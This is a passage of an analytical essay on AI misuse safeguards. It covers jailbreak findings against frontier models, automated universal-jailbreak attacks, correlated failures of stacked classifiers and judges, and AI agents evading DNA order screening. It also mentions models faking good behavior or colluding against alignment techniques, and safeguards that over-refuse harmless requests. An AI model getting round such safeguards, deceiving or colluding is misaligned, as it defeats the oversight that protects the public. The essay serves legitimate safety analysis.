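Even if classifiers wrongly refuse only one harmless conversation in 2,000, a single block is weak grounds for banning an account. Suppose a million conversations include ten with people planning a weapon, and the classifiers catch all ten. They would also block about 500 harmless conversations, so only about 2 percent of the blocked users would be dangerous. The provider therefore needs a longer record of what a user has asked before banning the account.

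### Repairing a classifier

When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on how serious the jailbreak is. A language model writes variations on the attack, and researchers use them to retrain the classifiers. Anthropic reports that this works well against attacks similar to the original, but less well against others.

The best-documented repair concerns hacking rather than biology. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for selected organizations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit for one. After learning of their report, the American government imposed export controls on both models on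 12 June. The controls barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a drawback that software patches seldom have.

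Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the Amazon researchers had only got into this margin. This is the company's account of its own failure, although the government's testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

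With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, so that governments and companies can agree on which ones are urgent. The draft scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

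Software makers have used similar ratings for years, and Mythos Preview made some of Microsoft's look too low. Jailbreak scores could also go out of date, because a jailbreak that gives little help with one model may give a lot with the next.

### Access for vetted scientists

Fable 5's biology safeguards were much stricter and blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had made the model's safeguards more cautious than ideal. Blocked questions went to one of the company's weaker Opus models, which could answer them but would be less help to somebody making a weapon.

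Much medical research looks like weapons research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studies of snake venom. So someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic considered waiting until its classifiers could tell legitimate research from dangerous work, but that would have delayed the model by weeks or months for programmers and everyone else.

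By August Anthropic had rewritten the classifiers' rules in consultation with experts. In the company's own tests, the new rules cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. The change mostly helped students, doctors and people with health questions. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would have to use Opus models for now.

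For these researchers, Anthropic relies on vetting. In 2025 it began exempting some organizations from certain classifiers after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules. It kept monitoring them and could turn the classifiers back on. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, describes a larger scheme. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but only vetted users get Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed for professional research. The American government helped set up the program for life scientists. At that point the program had enrolled its first participants, and only American organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

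Vetting resembles the clearances that the Air Force panel wanted its computers to enforce in 1972. It lets a provider judge a person once, from documents, instead of guessing at their intentions from each message. But a vetted scientist may have bad intentions or have their account stolen. People also share accounts, as Anthropic found with the reseller it banned. Small laboratories and those outside the United States may have to wait a long time for approval.

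### CB-1, CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level

How strict the safeguards need to be depends on what the model could do without them. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, much like the 2025 threshold, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 without its safeguards could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. To evaluate Mythos 5.1, it had specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, ran automated tests, and held an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of CB-2, so it kept the same safeguards.

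Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and thresholds are a crude guide. A model just below CB-2 gets the same protections as one that barely reached CB-1, though the first may be far more dangerous. Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology in Fable 5 suggests that it doesn't rely on the thresholds alone.

OpenAI has its own levels, and its "High" level in biology is close to CB-1. Its strictest recent limits concern hacking. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

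OpenAI responded with much the same layers as Anthropic. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. It also planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems.

### What independent testers found

Most of these results come from the companies that built the safeguards. The main outside check comes from AISI, whose experts attack leading models with the developers' cooperation. In its December 2025 report, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

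The effort had risen sharply, though. AISI compared how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the older system, but more than seven hours to find a new jailbreak for the newer one, about 40 times the effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

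The gains were uneven. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, and that some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI concluded that resistance depended on how much work the company had put into its defenses.

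Expert hours may soon be the wrong measure of how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developing such an attack takes skill, but running it may take more computing than human time.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in money instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost an unskilled attacker to find a universal jailbreak by automatically recombining known methods. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains tested included chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

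| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI found no jailbreak for two of the models, while AISI had broken every system it tested. These results are compatible because AISI's experts invented new attacks, while FAR.AI mostly recombined old ones. FAR.AI also excluded some attacks from the test, and it found that an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models.

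The low prices in the table make the high ones less valuable. Someone Claude refuses can use Grok instead, so Anthropic's classifiers protect the public only from help that Grok can't give. That protection may still be substantial for the most advanced help. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the day when anyone can get such help cheaply, which gives governments and scientists time to prepare.

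### What rising effort proves

Attacks on Chrome also became harder, but some of the evidence for that comes from real attackers. Google can examine the exploits that spies and criminals used, and brokers' price lists give some idea of what exploits cost. The evidence for AI safeguards comes almost entirely from people who were paid or invited to test them, on questions chosen by the testers or the developers, and it doesn't include jailbreaks that their finders keep secret.

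AISI's 40-fold increase is also based on a comparison of only two systems. They may have come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly any one company's safeguards improved. Biology was one of the best-defended subjects.

Hours without a success say less than they seem to. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *H* hours is

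e^(−*rH*),

which falls to 5 percent when *rH* is about 3. So the 1,700 hours that Cunningham and colleagues report can't rule out an average of one universal jailbreak for every 570 hours or so. A team of five working full time would put in that many hours in about three weeks.

The value of an hour of testing also depends on who does it. Participants in the public challenge spent about 11 hours each on average, and together produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. AISI's experts broke a different system in seven hours. The challenge's participants probably spent many of their hours learning what the experts already knew. A test in which hundreds of people spend a day or two each is therefore weak evidence of what a few specialists could do in six months.

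Whether seven hours is a serious obstacle depends on the attacker. It would deter somebody acting on impulse, and an amateur might never find a jailbreak alone. But seven hours, or even seventy, would barely delay a group that expects to spend a year on a biological weapon. Whoever finds a jailbreak can also share it, and the next user then needs only minutes. Anthropic monitors forums and black markets to catch shared jailbreaks, and its quick repairs limit how long they keep working. These measures do less against a group that keeps its jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly.

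These tests may overstate what an amateur could get from a broken safeguard, even though they understate what a patient expert could do to break it. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate danger, since its answers may be wrong or useless to a novice. Some jailbreaks also make the model noticeably less capable. Sharma and colleagues thought that many of their testers' best scores reflected weaknesses in the automatic grading, and that the answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's.

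## Whether safeguard layers fail together

Developers stack safeguards such as refusal training and classifiers because each one sometimes fails. The stack is much safer than its best layer only if the layers tend to fail on different requests.

### One in 10 billion or one in 1,000

Suppose a system has five layers, and each lets through one dangerous request in 100. If the layers fail independently, a request gets past all five with probability 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats every layer at once. Engineers who design industrial safety systems call that fraction the beta factor, β. If *p* is each layer's failure rate and *n* is the number of layers, the chance that they all fail together is about

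β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*.

Here the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, and the second is about one in 17 billion. The system fails ten million times as often as in the first calculation. Adding layers shrinks only the second term. Two layers would fail together about once in 925 requests, so the other three bring almost no benefit, whereas cutting β from 10 percent to 1 percent would make the system fail about a tenth as often. The model is crude because a real shared cause may defeat only some layers. Nobody knows β for AI safeguards.

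### Many programs for one problem

Relying on independent backups is a habit from hardware, where two pumps seldom wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software, which fails because of mistakes in its design. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions are run, and the majority answer is used. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

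Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without talking to one another, wrote the same program to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

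Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99 percent confidence level, the hypothesis that the program versions failed independently. In a passage that the engineering writer Ganssle quotes, they limited this conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

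Two researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had already offered an explanation in 1985, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that write and check software. Some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and each program gets a random tenth of those wrong and all the easy ones right. Each program then fails on 1 percent of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000, which is ten times as often as multiplying their failure rates predicts, although neither team copied from the other. More generally, if *b*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) are the chances that two programs fail on input *x*, they fail together at the rate

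E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

E[*b*] and E[*t*] are the two programs' average failure rates. The covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), is positive when both programs tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative when each is more reliable on the inputs where the other is less reliable, so a well-chosen pair can fail together less often than two programs that fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 test cases. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

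Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of the programs measured the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the first circle can be enormous, while the second is only as wide as the line. Programs written in different languages and by different models made this mistake. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ghanem cites a second 2026 preprint that also found AI-written programs failing together.

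Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote of every group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that had failed 10,469 times on its own. The other programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because two programs that make the same mistake outvote one that doesn't.

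### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Alignment techniques are meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which of them would fail under the same conditions. They examined seven techniques:

- Three kinds of feedback training, in which the model learns from people's ratings, from another model's ratings, or from a supervisor weaker than itself.
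- Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a task among weaker systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

The table groups the three kinds of feedback training together and lists the conditions under which Dung and Mai think each technique could fail.

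| Condition | Feedback training | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay its cost | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | Yes, unless people give the ratings | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
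| Narrow later training causes broad misbehavior | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behavior doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three kinds of feedback training are the easiest techniques to adopt, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection against the conditions in the table. Debate and representation engineering have the fewest weaknesses, but developers are least likely to adopt them because of the resources they require. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two, since at least one of them still works under every condition except the last.

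The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rests on judgment rather than experiments. A "yes" means only that a technique has a real chance of failing under that condition, so two in the same row don't establish a correlation. The paper also contradicts itself in places. Its table indicates that iterated amplification isn't vulnerable to faked good behavior or collusion, but its text says that both could happen.

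### Rules and judges for AI agents

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often real checks miss the same dangerous actions. The checks, or gates, decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran all five on 1,119 actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

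| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted to miss together | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4 and 10.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Two judges | 10.5 percent each | 1.1 percent | 5.2 percent |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. Each judge misses a share of 0.105, so if two judges were worth *n* independent layers, they would miss 0.105^*n* together. Setting that equal to 0.052 gives

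*n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

Across all the pairs, two judges gave as much protection as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge gave as much as 1.8 to 2.1. The ranges cover two ways of counting cases that a gate refers to a human. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek missed many of the same actions as the American judges.

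How well a layer scored alone was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. An extra package of rules cut the rule layer's misses by about 20 percent, but it caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

These results favor mixing rules with judges, but they don't prove that the two fail independently. Yang found no link between their failures, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges were about midway between failing independently and always failing together. Yang's project had also built the rules and added to them after they missed some of the test cases. Of 87 dangerous actions from areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 53 percent. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the gates, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

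### Seven layers under attack

An earlier study did include an attacker. Its researchers put seven safeguards around an open-weight model and ran an automated attack that adapted to each one. They measured how closely two layers' failures matched with a correlation, φ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when two layers always fail together. Two layers with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ fail together at the rate

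*p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If both rates are 1 percent, even a φ of 0.1 makes joint failures about 11 times as common as independence would.

According to Yang's summary of the study's first version, φ was positive for all 15 pairs of layers that the researchers could measure, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. When they compared only inputs of similar difficulty, judged by how many of the other layers had failed on them, almost every link faded. Which link survived depended on how they labeled the answers, so they concluded that they couldn't determine the cause from their data.

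The revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), acknowledges faults in the first. Some layers had faced the same random sequence of attacks, which made their failures look more alike. The first version also described layers as failing on the same inputs, although the attack had produced a different input for each layer.

They therefore added a control, running the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards. Any two of those runs succeeded on mostly the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62. In the new data, the 15 pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model, had values from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, well within the measurement error. The layers' failures were correlated, but no more strongly than the successes of two attacks on an unprotected model.

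Some requests may be easy to get answered whatever safeguards are in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that such differences in difficulty explained 71 percent of the correlation on one model but only 34 percent on another that refuses more readily. Yang's estimate for the judges ranged from 32 to 62 percent, depending on the other layers used to measure difficulty and how Yang counted referrals to a human.

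Shared blind spots can be mistaken for difficulty. If several judges have learned the same wrong idea of what is harmless, they will all miss the same requests, and a researcher who measures difficulty by counting misses will classify those requests as hard. Sorting requests by difficulty then hides the shared blind spots the researcher was looking for.

The cause of joint failures doesn't affect today's risk, since the request gets through either way, but it does affect what the developer should build next. In the hard-inputs example, a third program would cut joint failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, because each program has an independent chance of getting a hard input right. If the layers share a blind spot, a third layer of the same kind would miss the same requests, so the developer needs a different kind.

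### Monoculture in software

Software has shared weaknesses too. In 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security specialists warned that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk, an argument that Ghanem treats as a forerunner of the same worry about AI models. When most computers run the same system, an attacker can use one flaw against all of them, as happened with WannaCry.

Even when many computers share a weakness, the layers inside each computer can differ. The processor enforces non-executable memory, the operating system enforces the sandbox, and an offline backup depends on neither. Because the layers differ, an attack on Chrome usually takes a chain of different flaws.

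Some of these layers share more dependencies than others. Windows enforces all four limits in Chrome's sandbox, so one flaw in the Windows kernel could undo them together. The XZ backdoor got into both halves of OpenSSH at once. Engineers can often find dependencies like these by reading the design, but nobody can tell from two classifiers' weights what both have failed to learn.

Many AI safeguards also have a common origin. Anthropic trains its live classifiers on examples based on one list of rules, so a gap in that list could weaken them all. Ghanem names six things that two AI systems may share, including training data, an ancestor model and the tools around them. Buying the second system from another company changes only some of these, since companies train on much of the same public text.

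### Layers that differ in kind

Fixed rules are the simplest alternative. A limit on how many messages an account may send works the same way no matter how persuasive the messages are. But a rule covers only what its writer anticipated. One layer in the seven-layer test used a simple statistic, not a model, and was meant to catch odd text. It blocked almost nothing, so its difference from the other layers didn't help.

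Identity checks depend on documents and accounts, so a jailbreak that fools a classifier doesn't help a stranger pass as a vetted scientist. The checks fail for other reasons, such as a stolen account or a dishonest employee, which have little to do with how someone words a question.

DNA-synthesis screening happens outside the AI company. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist manufacturers, some of which compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms. This check doesn't depend on how the customer learned what to order, but it can't stop orders placed with manufacturers that don't screen, or weapons that need no ordered DNA.

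Even these layers could fail together if the first failure helps cause the next. For example, a person who has jailbroken a capable model can then ask it about the later checks. Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested identity checks or DNA screening, so the argument that they fail independently rests on how they work.

A human reviewer is also a different kind of check from a classifier, but perhaps less so after seeing the classifier's verdict. Ghanem suggests measuring this effect by comparing reviewers who record their judgment first with reviewers who see the verdict first.

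### What a test of independence would measure

A tester would give every layer the same inputs and record each verdict, even when an earlier layer has blocked the request. Dividing the rate at which layers fail together by the product of their separate failure rates gives 1 if the layers are independent. The ratio was about 4.7 for Yang's two judges and 0.9 for the rules paired with a judge. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for AI systems that write and check code, and recommends calculating it separately for each kind of flaw and again whenever a model changes.

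The tester also has to score the model with no safeguards, because layers that do nothing can appear to fail together. On shared inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed found two layers with a φ of exactly 1, but neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both were passing on the model's own answers.

Evaluators need to attack the assembled system, because separate tests of its parts can mislead. Without the guard model, the other six layers together let 57 percent of attacks succeed. The expected rate, based on how each layer did alone, was 47 percent, and the best of the six alone let through 65 percent. With the guard model included, 2 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 percent for the guard model on its own. A different automated attack got past the guard model 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort, so a layer tested against one attacker may do much worse against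 another.

The full stack of seven layers was also nearly unusable, refusing 83 percent of a set of harmless requests, including many that no layer refused by itself. The unprotected model refused 8 percent. Alotaibi and Ahmed used small open models from 2023 and publicly known safeguards, so their percentages are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems hold up.

No test of this kind could confirm a failure rate as low as one in 10 billion. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 billion tests without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. A shared cause that defeats every layer once in 1,000 requests is much easier to find. About 3,000 requests would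 give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, provided they resembled the requests a real attacker would send.

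## How much failure can be tolerated: card fraud and catastrophic misuse

Whether a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 requests is good enough depends on how much harm each failure does. The card business is thriving even though fraudsters take about one dollar in every 1,550 that moves through payment cards, a rate not much lower than one in 1,000. A bank can absorb the loss of a stolen $300, but nobody could do the same with the damage from a deliberately started pandemic.

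### What card fraud costs and who pays

Suppose a thief buys a $300 coat from the web shop with a stolen card number. The cardholder disputes the charge, and the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. The shop has already shipped the coat, and it also pays a dispute fee, typically £20 to £50 in Britain according to the website ExpertSure. If the thief had used a stolen chip card in person, the issuing bank would usually have borne the loss. American law limits a cardholder's share of unauthorized credit card charges to $50, and the big card networks waive even that. But cardholders sometimes have to fight for a reversal, as a victim of 1,700 scam charges did, according to a June 2026 Washington Post article.

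Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the trade newsletter Nilson Report. Its press release, reprinted in Mammoth Times' *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), puts the loss at 6.43 cents per $100 of card volume, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The United States had 26 percent of the volume and 42 percent of the fraud, or about 10 cents per $100, twice the rate elsewhere. American merchants pay far more in processing fees, which came to $172 billion on $11.24 trillion of purchases in 2023, or $1.53 per $100. Merchants build fees and fraud into their prices, so honest customers pay for both.

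A bank is better off tolerating some card fraud when preventing it would lose more profit than it saved. Banks could cut fraud further by refusing every purchase that looked slightly odd, but a stricter check might save 2 cents of fraud per $100 while turning away honest customers who would have brought in 5 cents of profit.

This works because the losses are small, numerous and mostly unrelated, so a large bank can predict its yearly total and set the money aside. Victims also complain within weeks, so the bank learns where its checks are weak. Online purchases from overseas merchants make up 3 percent of spending on Australian cards but 52 percent of the fraud, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

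The bank cancels a stolen card number as soon as it learns of the theft, which limits how much a thief can make from each number. The police never catch most small-time fraudsters, but they pursue the biggest ones. In 2010 American courts sentenced Albert Gonzalez to 20 years in prison for leading the theft of tens of millions of card numbers from retailers and a payment processor.

### Locks, punishment and undoing the damage

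The computer scientist Butler Lampson thought computer security should aim for about the same level of protection. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* points out that it is easy to break into a house and fairly safe to use a forged credit card a few times. People accept this because everyday security depends on the value of what a thief could take, on locks, and on punishment. Write *V* for the value of the loot, *c* for the cost of getting past the lock, *p* for the chance of being caught and *F* for the penalty. A calculating thief goes ahead only if

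*V* > *c* + *p* × *F*.

Suppose the loot is worth $500, the lock costs $50 to defeat, and the thief faces a 5 percent chance of a penalty as bad as losing $20,000. The lock alone would not stop the theft, but the penalty raises the thief's expected cost to $1,050, which is more than the loot is worth, so the thief does not attempt it.

Lampson (2016) added recovery, which repairs damaged data by undoing the change, for example by restoring an older copy. Recovery can't make stolen information secret again. In *Perspectives on Security* (2015), he complained of a "continued misguided search for perfection" that followed the lead of the National Security Agency, whose computer security center had rated verified kernels.

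The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko made a broader argument in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*. According to the abstract in Schneier's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, the world was doing remarkably well and had suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes people had predicted. Odlyzko credited "chewing gum and baling wire", meaning improvised versions of the methods that protect the physical world. He told Communications of the ACM that known measures could have prevented most of the damaging attacks, and argued that organizations hadn't adopted them because they mainly faced ordinary crime and mistakes.

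SolarWinds and the CrowdStrike outage have happened since then, but nothing has clearly refuted him. But his evidence mostly concerns thieves and spies, so it is a much weaker guide to an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Most of the remedies that make card fraud tolerable would fail against an engineered pandemic. A bank can cancel a card number, but a virus copies itself and may reach many cities before doctors recognize it. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years. No insurer could cover losses on that scale or compensate the dead. Punishment deters only people who expect to be caught and care what happens to them afterward. Banks use yearly statistics to learn how much fraud they can tolerate, but that method wouldn't work for engineered pandemics because the first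 one might be catastrophic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a general version of this worry in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", anybody could have built a nuclear weapon from common materials. Ordinary policing would then be inadequate, because it tolerates some crime, and a few murderers with such weapons could destroy cities. His real-world example is do-it-yourself biology that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

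In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe call it an open question whether the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They think it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. Their remedy is also frightening, because a civilization that drew a black ball could survive only with unprecedented preventive policing or global governance, which might mean watching everybody all the time.

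The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also thought that reasoning from very unlikely extremes tends to produce bad policy. Some evidence that small groups are becoming able to do more damage now exists for biology.

### Two hundred attempts a year

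Suppose 200 groups a year are capable of using an AI model to make a biological weapon, and all of them try. The safeguards stop each group with 99 percent probability, counting everything the group tries that year. If *q* is the chance that one group gets through and *n* is the number of groups, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* = 0.01 and *n* = 200, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. A bank that stopped 99 percent of 200 thefts of $500 would lose $1,000 on average and consider that a good result. The table shows how much better the safeguards would have to be to make even one failure unlikely.

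| Chance that one group gets through | At least one in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87 percent | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 percent | 86 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 percent | 10 percent |

Stacking more safeguards of the same kind probably won't reduce the failure rate to one in 20,000, because layers that share a weakness fail together. Groups may also exploit the same weakness. If all 200 relied on the same jailbreak, the chance that any got through would be lower than the table shows, but many would get through at once if it worked.

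The figure of 200 capable groups is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. With two groups, safeguards that stop 99 percent would leave a 2 percent chance of a failure in a year. Keeping the number of capable groups small therefore helps as much as improving the safeguards, and the fear is that AI will increase that number.

The calculation also leaves out a step, since a group that gets answers from a model still has to make the weapon. Let *s* be the chance that it then succeeds without anyone stopping it. Each group causes a catastrophe with probability *q* × *s*. If *s* is 1 in 200, safeguards that stop 99 percent of groups are enough to bring the yearly chance of catastrophe down to 1 percent, but with the same safeguards the chance is 18 percent if *s* is 1 in 10. Some groups might also have succeeded without AI, and safeguards on a model can't prevent those attacks.

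### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on how much a model helps novices do laboratory biology comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received only the goals and safety training, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

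The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2 percent (4 people) | 6.6 percent (5 people) |
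| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. On most tasks, people with AI models got further through the steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

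Few people in either group completed the core tasks, although experts and practiced forecasters had predicted in a companion survey that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would. With so few successes, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have failed to detect it about two times in three.

Other limits make the finding hard to apply to a real attack. The laboratory was fully equipped, and participants didn't have to obtain their own materials, as a real group would. They also worked on the tasks separately and never had to carry out a whole project. But a determined group would probably have learned to use the models better than the AI group did, since two in five of that group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Nine of the 153 novices did complete the core tasks, so inexperience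 stops most people but not all.

One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the result should lower estimates of the risk somewhat. The organizer also warned that the trial tested only novices doing established laboratory work. It did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, which is much harder to study.

### What has changed since the trial

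The trial's models are already old. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND reread the participants' conversations to find out why the models hadn't helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models gave better answers. So some of the difficulty that had seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill was due to the models' mistakes. That doesn't show that novices would succeed with 2026 models, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial of them.

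Studies that test people at a computer find much larger effects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, on eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It also reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at several kinds of computer work, including evading DNA order screening. If a model can help a group evade that screening, multiplying *q* by *s* understates the risk.

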